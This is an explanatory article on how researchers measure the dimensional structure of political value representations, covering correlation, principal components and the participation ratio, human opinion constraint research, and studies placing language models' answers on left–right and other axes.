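# Dimensional structure of value representations in language models

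## What does it mean for values to have dimensions?

The dimensional structure of value representations in language models is the pattern in which a model's answers on different moral and political issues vary together. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. People ask it about taxes, abortion, religion and immigration. Its expressed values are the preferences and judgements it states or acts on in its outputs, whether or not it has inner experience.

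Answers to political questions might all follow from a single axis, running from left or liberal positions to right or conservative ones, so that an answer about taxes would be enough to predict the answer about abortion. Or the issues might vary independently, so that a full description needs a separate number for each. Most real cases fall somewhere between. Political scientists have long studied this question in voters, and psychologists have studied it in personality, using surveys and a few related statistical methods. Researchers now apply the same methods to language models. In this research, an item is one question or statement in a survey, and a dimension is an independent line of variation shared by the answers to many items.

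Two people, Ana and Ben, answer five items on a scale from 0 (furthest right) to 10 (furthest left). Ana answers 7 to everything. Ben answers 9 on taxes, health care and climate, and 4 on abortion and immigration. Both average 7, so a researcher who kept only the average would record them as politically identical, although Ana leans left on every issue and Ben leans right on two. The average gives a person's position, which is where they stand on a dimension. Structure is the pattern of which answers tend to go together, and two people are too few to show it. Two more people, Carla and Dev, give the mirror image of Ana's and Ben's answers, so both average 3.

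| | Taxes | Health care | Climate | Abortion | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Carla | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

In a population of people like Ana and Carla, a person's answer on taxes predicts their answer on abortion. The same is true in a population of people like Ben and Dev, except that people further left on taxes are further right on abortion. That population also varies along a single dimension, but the dimension is not the left–right axis. With all four people in the table, the tax answer still predicts the answers on health care and climate, but not on abortion, so there are two dimensions.

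Political scientists use the term "constraint" for how well someone's opinion on one issue predicts their opinion on another. Many real people are like Ben. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) draws on research finding that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that consistent ideology is concentrated among the politically engaged.

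### From a table of answers to a correlation matrix

Every method described below can start from a table like the one above, with a row for each respondent and a column for each item. The next step is to compare the columns in pairs using a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two columns follow a straight line. Its square is the share of the variation in one item that the other predicts, so a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% and one of 0.6 for 36%. The correlation matrix is the grid of these coefficients, with 1s down the diagonal because each item correlates perfectly with itself. For the four people above, the matrix has a block of 1s for taxes, health care and climate, another for abortion and immigration, and zeros everywhere else.

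Computing a correlation involves subtracting each item's mean and dividing by its spread, so the correlation matrix would not change if all four people moved one point to the left on every item. A population that is far to the left on average can therefore have any correlation structure.

Describing values by their dimensions also leaves out how much respondents differ, since a left–right divide can be clear even in a population whose members barely differ. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, had models answer as 1,991 Chilean adults and placed the real and simulated people on a two-dimensional map of their policy choices. With one model, the simulated left and right camps were 59% as far apart as the human camps, but the variance among the simulated people was only 6% of the human variance.

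### Components, factors and maps

Principal component analysis treats the respondents as a cloud of points, with one coordinate for each item. It finds the straight line through the cloud along which respondents differ most, then the line at right angles to it along which they differ most of what remains, and so on until there are as many lines as items. These lines are the components, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue. In the four-person table, the first component combines taxes, health care and climate and accounts for 60% of the variance, and the second combines abortion and immigration and accounts for the other 40%. The procedure doesn't label the components. A researcher does that after looking at which items weigh most on each, and it would be wrong to label the first component here a left–right axis.

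Factor analysis assumes that unobserved variables cause the correlations between items, whereas principal component analysis only re-describes the data (Del Giudice, 2020, *Effective Dimensionality*). It models each answer as a hidden factor multiplied by a weight, called the item's loading, plus a remainder specific to that item. If a single factor underlies two items, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so two loadings of 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.64. The analyst must decide how many factors to keep, and there are dozens of rules for doing so. Some keep enough factors to account for 80% or 90% of the variance. Parallel analysis, which performs better, keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those of random data. Even then, minor fluctuations in the data can add or remove a factor.

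Multidimensional scaling places items (or respondents) on a map so that the distances between them match the dissimilarities in the data as closely as possible. The analyst chooses the number of dimensions, usually two. With correlations turned into distances, the five items above would fall on just two points. The method suits data in which only similarities are available, and it shows which items lie near each other, which is hard to see in a list of loadings. But it can produce a two-dimensional map even when the data need more dimensions, so the size of the misfit matters as much as the map.

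### The participation ratio

All three methods leave the analyst to decide how many dimensions to count. Effective dimensionality avoids that decision by allowing fractions. In Del Giudice's definition it is the equivalent number of independent dimensions, each with equal variance, that would produce the same overall pattern of covariation. The measure of it used most often for language models is the participation ratio:

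PR = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

If one component holds all the variance the ratio is 1, and if n components share it equally the ratio is n.

For a correlation matrix the formula simplifies, and no eigenvalues need computing. Each of the n standardised items contributes a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues sum to n and the top of the fraction is n². The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix. The n diagonal entries contribute n. The other n(n−1) entries contribute n(n−1) times the mean squared correlation. Dividing top and bottom by n gives:

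PR = n / (1 + (n−1) × mean squared correlation)

*The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for covariances and applies it to recordings from zebrafish brains. Setting every variance to 1 turns that formula into the line above. The correlations are squared, so their signs don't affect the result, and neither does the direction in which a survey codes its answers. For the four people in the table, four of the ten pairs of items correlate perfectly and the other six don't correlate at all. The mean squared correlation is therefore 0.4, and the ratio is 5 / 2.6, or about 1.9. It is slightly below 2 because the two blocks differ in size.

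Survey data never form perfect blocks. In a more realistic example, every pair of the five items has the same correlation. The first eigenvalue is then 1 plus four times that correlation, and each of the other four is 1 minus the correlation.

| Correlation between every pair | First eigenvalue | Share of variance in first component | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 20% | 5.0 |
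| 0.2 | 1.8 | 36% | 4.3 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 68% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 100% | 1.0 |

The 36% in the second row is weaker evidence of a dominant axis than it seems, because five unrelated items would already put 20% in each component. The same row shows why a count of factors and a participation ratio can differ and both be correct. A single common factor reproduces the correlations of 0.2 perfectly, so a factor analyst would report one dimension. The participation ratio is 4.3 because most of the variation in answers to each item is unrelated to that factor. Readers who see political opinions described as "one-dimensional" need to know which of the two the writer measured.

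The ratio also depends on how many items the survey has, so it can be meaningfully compared only between groups that answered the same items. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, worked out the equal-correlation case for neurons in rats and found a ceiling of 1 divided by the squared correlation. If every pair of survey items has a correlation of 0.6, the ratio can't exceed 2.8, however long the survey is. If the correlation is 0.2, the ceiling is 25, and a fifteen-item survey gives 9.6. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured a similar ratio, 9.7, for real Europeans answering fifteen attitude questions, but about 5 when two language models simulated the same people.

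Two populations can have the same participation ratio even when their variance is distributed differently. In an example from Wang and colleagues, eigenvalues of 7, 7 and 1 give a ratio of 2.27, as do eigenvalues of 9, 3 and 3, but the first set describes two equal axes and a weak third, while the second describes one leading axis and two weaker ones. This difference matters when testing for a left–right collapse, so the first component's share of the variance should be reported with the ratio.

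Careless answers raise the ratio because random error weakens correlations. Suppose the true correlations among five items are 0.6, but only 70% of the variation in each answer is stable (a reliability of 0.7). The observed correlations drop to 0.42 and the ratio rises from 2.0 to 2.9. Del Giudice describes the standard correction, which divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two items' reliabilities. The problem is worse for language models because their randomness is adjustable. Bang and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model pick its words more randomly, brought correlations between issues closer to human levels mainly by making each simulated person answer less consistently. Small samples lower the ratio because chance correlations among few respondents look like structure.

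### Whose answers vary?

All of these methods need variation between rows, because dimensions are a property of a population. A single language model that answers a questionnaire once supplies only one row. Each column then contains one number and has no variance, so the correlation between two columns is undefined (zero divided by zero). A model that answers 7 to everything resembles Ana, who fits equally well in a population with one dimension and in the four-person table, which has two. Similarly, finding that a model leans left on all sixty items of a questionnaire shows its position but doesn't show whether one ideology generates all its answers.

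Asking the same model again adds rows without adding much information. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examined one survey item that 31 models each answered twenty times in the character of each of thirty real people. The twenty answers for a given character were nearly identical, with an average standard deviation of 0.21 points on a five-point scale. The remaining variation is mostly chance. If the model gets each question in a separate conversation, the expected correlation between chance variation in its answers on taxes and on abortion is zero. The participation ratio for five items would therefore be near 5 even for a model with a rigid ideology.

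Researchers therefore have to construct a population, and what a correlation means depends on which one they choose. One option is for each row to hold a different model's default answers, the ones it gives when it isn't playing a character. A correlation between taxes and abortion then means that models further left on one are also further left on the other. The correlation could be zero even if every model were left of centre. This option also provides few rows. Twenty models answering sixty unrelated items at random would produce a participation ratio of about 15 instead of 60, purely because there are so few models. The rows aren't independent either, because models from the same developer share data and training methods.

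Another option is to keep one model and vary the character it plays. A simulated respondent is a model told to answer as a person with a stated profile, or persona. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 of them, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and asked every question in a separate call so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. Correlations across simulated respondents show which opinions the model portrays as going together in other people. They also depend on what the profiles contain, because answers to different questions will move together if the same few details steer them. Answers about taxes and abortion might be strongly correlated across the characters a model plays, but not across the default answers of its different versions or of competing models.

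The number of dimensions can depend on which population is measured. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which studies the variety of open-ended text rather than survey answers, computes the participation ratio within each model, between models and for all outputs pooled. These are separate quantities, and the pooled figure need not equal the sum of the other two.

A population can also consist of versions of one model that a researcher has retrained or prompted on a particular issue. For example, the researcher might move the model to the right on taxes and then check whether its answers on abortion also move. A change on issues that the new training data or prompt did not mention is called spillover. Unlike the other designs, this one tests cause and effect. Two opinions may be correlated across thousands of simulated people even if changing one does not change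 the other. However, the pattern depends heavily on which issues the researcher chose to change.

Directions inside a network are different from dimensions in a model's answers. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a direction is a vector in the space of those numbers that represents a concept. Researchers can also compute a participation ratio for activations, and *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) deals with doing so reliably from a limited sample. Here the rows of the data are pieces of text and the columns are units of the network, so the ratio measures how many ways activations vary from text to text. A model that has learned to predict both socialist pamphlets and conservative sermons can predict better by encoding the difference between them. It could encode that difference along one direction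 even if its default answers don't vary along a single axis.

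## How far do people's opinions line up on one axis?

Most people's opinions on one political issue poorly predict their opinions on another, whereas politicians' opinions fit a left–right axis fairly well. The classic demonstration is Converse (1964), *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*. It compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a sample of the national electorate on four domestic and three foreign issues, including federal aid to schools, guaranteed employment and economic aid to other countries. Its measure of association uses only the order of people's answers and ranges from −1 to 1, like a correlation. The table gives the average absolute value.

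| Average association | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between a domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between an issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Two domestic issues were slightly less strongly associated among the public than a domestic and a foreign issue were among the candidates. If the individual coefficients are treated as ordinary correlations, which is only roughly right, the participation ratio for the seven issues is about 3.6 among the candidates and 5.7 among the public. Even the candidates' opinions were some way from one-dimensional, partly because their views on military aid were almost unrelated to their views on domestic policy.

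The public's opinions were less closely related than the candidates', and in at least one case they were related in the opposite direction. Candidates who favoured federal aid to schools tended to favour an active American role abroad (0.35), which was the usual liberal combination at the time. Members of the public who favoured federal aid were slightly less likely to favour an active role abroad (−0.17).

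Converse's explanation was that very few people work out an ideology for themselves. Others pick up a ready-made package of positions, along with the idea that the positions belong together, and people who pay little attention to politics never pick it up. The positions in a package can change. By the 1960s the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of small-town Republicans, but eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left. The public's opinions were more strongly associated when the link between them was obvious. Answers on school desegregation and on fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs and housing had an association of 0.57, higher than any pair in the main comparison. Among the candidates, a similar pair of questions had an association of only 0.31.

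Low correlations across a population could also mean that each voter has a coherent but personal outlook. Converse tested this by checking whether people's opinions stayed the same over time. In interviews about two years apart, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side on a typical issue both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from guessing. From voting records, he estimated that figure at about 18 in 20 for members of Congress. He also found that answers in the first of three interviews predicted answers in the third just as accurately as answers in the second did. If people changed their minds gradually, the second interview would be expected to predict the third better. Converse concluded that some people had fixed opinions on an issue and the rest answered more or less at random.

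### Weak opinions or vague questions

The same evidence fits a more charitable explanation, in which everyone has a fixed opinion but a vague question adds new error to each answer. The correlation between answers in any two interviews would then equal the question's reliability, however far apart the interviews were, which is the pattern Converse found. Achen's *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) estimated this kind of error and concluded that it explained nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study.

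Averaging answers to several questions on the same subject cancels much of the measurement error. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) did this in *The Strength of Issues* and argued that many people hold stable opinions on broad subjects, though some political scientists remain sceptical.

It is possible to work out roughly how much averaging helps. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, took 47 issues from the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys, and sorted them into economic, civil rights, moral and foreign policy domains. Two issues from the same domain had an average correlation of 0.23, and two from different domains 0.12. If a researcher averages k such questions in each of two domains, the expected correlation between the averages is:

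k × 0.12 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.23)

With ten questions in each domain, the correlation rises from 0.12 to 0.39, and no number of questions can raise it above 0.52. At that ceiling, opinions in one domain would account for about 27% of the variation in another. Measurement error therefore hides much of the structure, but opinions would not fall on a single axis even without it. The ceiling also overstates how well one specific opinion predicts another, because averaging removes real differences between a person's opinions as well as error. For example, a social liberal who opposes abortion would look only a little less liberal on average.

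Vague questions may also have widened the gap between Converse's candidates and voters, because he did not ask the two groups identical questions. For example, he asked the candidates about military aid but asked the public about keeping American soldiers abroad.

### Sorting into parties

People's opinions can line up more closely with their party while remaining almost as loosely connected to each other as before. Baldassarri and Gelman found this in US data from 1972 to 2004. The average correlation between an issue and party identification was 0.17, and it rose by 0.05 a decade (0.08 for moral issues). The average correlation between two issues was 0.15 and rose by only 0.02 a decade. They interpret this as the parties moving apart, which made it easier for voters to choose the one that suited them. In 2004, 85% of self-declared Republicans still either did not call themselves conservative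 or took a non-conservative position on abortion, affirmative action or health insurance.

The two trends are compatible. If party is the only thing connecting two issues, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with party. Two issues that each have a correlation of 0.1 with party would have a correlation of 0.01 with each other, and raising both party correlations to 0.25 would bring that only to about 0.06. This increase of 0.05 is close to what Baldassarri and Gelman observed over three decades, so sorting alone might account for the increase they found. Opinions on moral and civil rights issues became consistent faster among richer voters and those interested in politics.

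Later research suggests that the wider public has begun to change as well. The Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, an interview with several political researchers, covers work by Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy, who found that Americans' positions on different issues were increasingly aligned with one another and with their party. But the correlation between issues started low. Even if it had risen twice as fast from 2004 onwards as it did before, the average correlation between two issues would still be below 0.3 in the mid-2020s.

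Opinions in Europe are only loosely connected. The typical correlation between them in the survey that Suchecki and Florès used is about 0.2, similar to the coefficients for Converse's voters, although the questions were different.

### Why one dimension fits legislators

Political scientists usually place members of Congress on a left–right axis with DW-NOMINATE, a method that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. It uses only how members voted, not the content of the bills. Voteview publishes the scores, and its *About the project* page compares the result to a road map on which legislators with similar voting records are close together.

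The model gives each legislator a fixed "ideal point" and each vote two locations, one for yea and one for nay. *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R* describes this setup for a closely related version of the method. Legislators usually choose the nearer location, with some random error. If yea is at −0.6 and nay at 0.2, the midpoint is −0.2, and legislators to the left of it should mostly vote yea. Because none of these locations are known in advance, the program starts with a rough guess at the legislators' positions and finds the vote locations that make the recorded votes most probable. It then adjusts the legislators' positions to fit, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

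For most of American history, the first dimension has run from liberal to conservative. The second captures divisions within the parties, such as the one between northern and southern Democrats over civil rights in the mid-twentieth century.

One dimension predicts legislators' votes much better than it predicts voters' opinions, partly because legislators know their party's set of positions and have reasons to stick to it. Party leaders influence which bills reach a vote and press members to vote together. A survey respondent answers alone and faces no penalty for an unusual combination of views.

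The gap between the parties also affects the measurement. Suppose two parties of equal size have averages four within-party standard deviations apart on each of fifteen issues. Within each party, members disagree on every issue, but their opinions on different issues are unrelated. Across the whole chamber, any two issues then have a correlation of 0.8, and the participation ratio is 1.5, compared with 15 within either party. The chamber looks almost one-dimensional even though each party contains fifteen separate disagreements. The same thing can happen in any sample that mixes two distant groups, including simulated liberals and conservatives.

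Converse's definition of constraint had a dynamic part, in which changing one opinion leads a person to adjust others. Coppock and Green (2022) found no such effect in a sample of political elites, although elites' opinions are consistent at any one time. Based on an experiment, they suggest that this consistency arises because elites may be more likely to be chided for expressing inconsistent positions.

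### Outside the United States

In American politics, conservatives tend to oppose both abortion and redistribution. In most countries, cultural and economic conservatism are unrelated or negatively correlated. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, examined World Values Survey answers from about 326,000 people in 99 countries, collected between 1989 and 2014. They correlated three cultural attitudes with two economic ones within each country. On average across countries, all six correlations were negative, meaning that people with more right-wing cultural attitudes tended to have more left-wing economic ones.

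| Cultural attitude | Economic attitude | Countries | Average correlation | Countries significantly positive | Countries significantly negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual morality | Social welfare | 98 | −0.027 | 15.3% | 37.8% |
| Sexual morality | Business ownership | 96 | −0.023 | 20.8% | 35.4% |
| Immigration | Social welfare | 81 | −0.046 | 11.1% | 46.9% |
| Immigration | Business ownership | 81 | −0.058 | 7.4% | 58.0% |
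| Women's role in the workforce | Social welfare | 98 | −0.013 | 12.2% | 36.7% |
| Women's role in the workforce | Business ownership | 97 | −0.023 | 8.2% | 34.0% |

The largest of these average correlations, −0.058, accounts for only 0.3% of the variation, so cultural and economic attitudes are usually close to independent. Correcting for measurement error doesn't change this much. The two welfare questions had a correlation of only 0.22 with each other, and the two sexual morality questions 0.41. Allowing for this would move the average correlation between welfare and sexual morality from −0.027 to about −0.06.

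The negative pattern is clearest in post-communist countries. Between 52% and 84% of these countries, depending on the pair of attitudes, had a significantly negative correlation, and at most 7% had a significantly positive one. Malka and colleagues describe the pattern as a contrast between protection and freedom, in which some people want the state to protect both traditional culture and their material security, and others want less intervention in either. People with less education or lower incomes tended to be further right on culture and further left on economics. So did people who put more weight on security and tradition, which the researchers measured with questions based on Schwartz's theory of basic values.

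Cultural and economic conservatism were positively correlated mainly among politically engaged people in developed and less traditional countries, and even there the correlation was weak or absent. This fits Converse's account, in which people learn from political debate which opinions go together, although survey correlations can't show that the debate is the cause.

A single left–right axis therefore describes some populations, such as the US Congress, but not values in general. Whether a language model's values have "collapsed" depends on the population it is compared with. If a set of models answered Converse's seven questions with a participation ratio of 3.6, they would look similar to his candidates but unusually one-dimensional compared with his voters.

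## Do the models' own answers line up from left to right?

Language models' own answers lean left on most American issues, but a model that is liberal on health care, for example, can be conservative on policing. The most detailed evidence comes from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025). In a 2026 revision, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 43 models questions that American voters, legislators and judges had already answered, which let them place models and people on the same scales.

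The comparison with voters used 46 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, on subjects such as abortion, climate change, gun control and immigration. Each model played the role of a US voter and said whether it supported or opposed each policy. The role specified no party, age or religion, so the responses are close to default answers, though not quite the same. Removing the role changed the answers no more than rewording it did. In both cases, agreement with the original answers, corrected for chance, averaged about 0.7 out of 1.

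Aldahoul and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis on voters and models together and used the first component as a left–right scale. Strong Republicans averaged about +4.2 and strong Democrats about −3. Every model had a negative score. The most conservative models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. The most liberal, including GPT-4o, were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

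The component accounts for 32% of the variation in answers, but this figure almost entirely reflects the voters. The table contains 60,000 voters and about 40 models, so the figure would hardly change if the models' answers had a completely different structure.

On a scale where the average strong Democrat is at 0 and the average strong Republican is at 1, the median voter is near 0.30. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were below 0, and about 3% were above 1. Most models were to the left of strong Democrats on health care, government spending, climate and welfare, but between strong Democrats and strong Republicans on gun control, immigration and taxes.

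Among eight models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared in detail, the most conservative model differed by issue. It was Claude on abortion, Gemini on climate and a small open model called Calme on policing. Mistral Large was liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. If one left–right position governed all the answers, the same model would tend to be the most conservative on every issue. GPT-4o came closest to being consistently partisan. These scores are coarse because each of the eight areas has only about six of the 46 questions, so one changed answer can noticeably move a model's score.

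### Moderate on one dimension, liberal on another

The same models looked more moderate next to members of Congress. Aldahoul and colleagues had them vote on 1,221 bills and placed them on a two-dimensional map with 1,327 legislators, using a method related to DW-NOMINATE. The two dimensions gave different results, which a single left–right score would have hidden. On the first, the models were spread across the gap between the parties. On the second, which researchers usually associate with civil rights and social justice, Aldahoul and colleagues concluded that most models were more liberal than most Democrats.

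The conclusion that the models' votes don't fit the party axis is better supported than the conclusion that they are very liberal on civil rights. The paper contradicts itself about which end of the second dimension is liberal. It describes the positive end as conservative in one passage, yet it counts most models as liberal although they are at that end. The civil rights label also comes largely from the mid-twentieth century, but these votes began in 2007. And since the models fall outside the range of most legislators on this dimension, it might have little to do with civil rights. For example, it could reflect a tendency to approve any bill with an appealing description, which a legislator under pressure from party leaders would not share.

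The models' ranking from liberal to conservative also changed between the two exercises. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when voting on bills and among the most liberal when answering as a voter, while Phi 3.5 MoE did the reverse. Some of this is probably noise. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the most liberal models when voting on bills, is very small, and its answers depended on the order of the options. But if a single position produced a model's answers in both roles, the ranking should have been more stable.

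### Consistency or one-sidedness?

Aldahoul and colleagues also tried to measure how ideologically consistent each model was. They coded every conservative answer as +1 and every liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's 46 answers. A respondent who always takes the same side has a variance of 0, and one who splits evenly has a variance of 1. The median voter scored about 0.79, strong partisans averaged 0.61 and models averaged 0.60. On this measure, the models were about as consistent as strong partisans, although the researchers liken them to the median voter in their introduction.

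This variance is a restatement of position. The square of +1 or −1 is always 1, so:

variance = 1 − (mean answer)²

A variance of 0.60 means that about 82% of a model's answers are on one side, and 0.79 means about 73%. The variance doesn't depend on which answers go together. A model with 37 liberal and 9 conservative answers has a variance of 0.63 whether the nine conservative answers all concern policing and guns or are scattered across every issue. If they all concern policing and guns, the model's views have a clear structure that isn't left–right, but if they are scattered, its views may have no structure.

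Aldahoul and colleagues compared three "base" models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model an assistant. The base models were mostly near the political centre, and the tuned versions were close to strong Democrats. The variance also fell, which the researchers interpret as a sign that tuning makes a model's views more coherent. But under the formula, any move away from an even split reduces the variance, so the fall adds nothing to the finding that the models moved left.

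The variance was much higher when the models ruled on Supreme Court cases, with a median of 0.99. Their rulings were split almost evenly between the usual votes of Republican-appointed and Democratic-appointed justices. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the text of a case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. If so, the models' answers to survey questions are one-sided partly because the models recognise the political meaning of the questions.

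### Economic, cultural and authority scores

Giving the same models several tests lets researchers check whether scores with similar names measure the same thing. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three online political tests to 26 models, though their map of positions shows 33. They report that 96.3% fell in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass, a test with an economic and a social axis. They also tried ten wordings of the prompt on seven of the models. Differences between models accounted for 90–98% of the variation in scores on the axes they highlight, and the wording accounted for less than 2%.

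The economic axes of the three tests agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 between the Political Compass and the other two. Despite its name, the social axis had a correlation of only 0.03 with a measure of attitudes to authority, compared with 0.72 for a measure of cultural progressivism. If all the models' answers followed one axis, every reliable score should correlate strongly with every other, so a correlation near zero is evidence for at least two dimensions. It could also arise if the models barely differed in their attitudes to authority, so that their scores on it were mostly noise.

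These correlations probably rest on fewer than 26 models. The p-values that Sakhawat and colleagues report are far too small for 26 rows of data. They fit about 70 rows, which is what seven models with ten prompt wordings each would produce. With seven independent models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to reach the usual 5% significance level. The correlation for economics is well above that, but the one between the social axis and cultural progressivism is below it.

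### Grok and the Swedish election

People ask models to write things more often than to fill in questionnaires. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), in *IssueBench*, therefore built a large collection of realistic writing requests for measuring bias on particular issues. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted it to Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They combined 107 propositions, such as "Sweden should adopt the euro", with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, favourable and unfavourable), and sent every combination to six models, making 148,302 requests in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text on a scale from −2 (purely opposed to the proposition) to +2 (purely supportive). Human coders had not finished checking its classifications.

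With the neutral framing, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles across the 107 propositions. Each had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the other five models. Grok's average correlation was lower, at 0.63, and it differed from the others mainly on migration, crime and gender. GPT mostly wrote balanced texts.

| Proposition | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
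| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |

The two propositions on gender, a third legal gender and the repeal of the existing reform, point in opposite political directions. Grok was more conservative than the other five models on both, so it was not simply agreeing more often. The other five tended to support both propositions, which means their scores must partly reflect how the request was worded. The gap between Grok and the rest is therefore more informative than either score alone.

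None of the gaps that Bruinsma and colleagues single out concerns taxes, so Grok may differ mainly on cultural issues, and perhaps not on all of them. Aldahoul and colleagues took the opening questions from about 1,000 real political conversations with ChatGPT and put them to five other models. Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance, but on criminal justice and economic systems it was about as liberal as the most liberal models. The two studies used different versions of Grok, and the three AI judges that rated the conversations often disagreed. Even so, the label "right-wing" would not predict Grok's answers in both studies.

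Chalmers University of Technology's headline *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) also needs careful reading, because a model can land in the middle by writing neutral texts as well as by taking centrist positions. Bruinsma and colleagues measured the average distance between each model's scores and the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, although Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates, and no model's distances to different parties differed significantly. The parties' positions can only be −2, −1, +1 or +2, while a balanced text scores 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and all the measured distances fall within that range, from 1.45 to 1.92.

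### Attitudes to China

Left–right tests barely cover some political disagreements. An American liberal and an American conservative may both reject the Chinese government's account of Taiwan, so a model's view on taxes may not help predict its view on Taiwan. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions about China. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, portrayed the Chinese government favourably or sided with state authority.

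Recent Chinese models often endorsed official positions, but GLM-5.3 Flash, among other exceptions, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. A Swedish questionnaire would not reveal this tendency. In the Swedish study, DeepSeek's average correlation with the other models was 0.81, almost the same as Claude's 0.82.

Most models gave answers more favourable to China when Ozerov asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the gap was much larger for Chinese models. Telling models they worked for a company in the United States generally made them less favourable, and forcing them to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially. A model's position on this dimension therefore depends partly on who seems to be asking. Ozerov's single score also combines factual claims, opinions and attitudes to state authority, which might vary separately. Showing that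 this score is independent of the left–right axis would require measuring both in the same models.

### A map made from policy choices

Another method starts from choices between policies instead of agreement with statements. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) developed it, and *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reused it to compare newer models with American politicians.

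A model must choose which of two proposals it would prefer the US government to implement. The proposals come from a list of 136, covering 18 areas from health care to trade. There are 9,180 possible pairs, so an algorithm chooses the most informative ones, often pairs in which the model seems to value both proposals about equally.

The next step turns these choices into a score, or utility, for each policy. The researchers use a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the utility of a policy varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing policy x over policy y is then:

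P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the two policies into a probability. If their means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the first policy 84% of the time. Fitting the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices gives each model a list of 136 mean utilities.

Mazeika and colleagues tested how well such scores describe models' preferences, using 500 outcomes on many subjects. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Preferences can be free of cycles without lining up from left to right. For example, a model could rank a wealth tax first, a border wall second and free university tuition third.

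Phan and colleagues built their map from lists of utilities for 38 American politicians and party platforms, taken from the earlier project. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, make the underlying choices in character, because the real politicians had not made them. The axes come from a principal component analysis of the 38 lists. Phan and colleagues then projected other models onto these fixed axes. To project a model, they subtracted the politicians' average utility for each policy from the model's own, multiplied the difference by that policy's weight on the axis, and added up the products.

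| Name | Type | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Simulated politician | −11.6 | +2.1 |
| Joe Biden | Simulated politician | −9.4 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Model | −8.1 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Model | −8.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | −5.0 | −3.1 |
| Tulsi Gabbard | Simulated politician | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | Model | +3.0 | −0.9 |
| Mitt Romney | Simulated politician | +9.5 | −2.6 |
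| Donald Trump | Simulated politician | +9.7 | −0.4 |
| Ted Cruz | Simulated politician | +10.6 | +1.2 |

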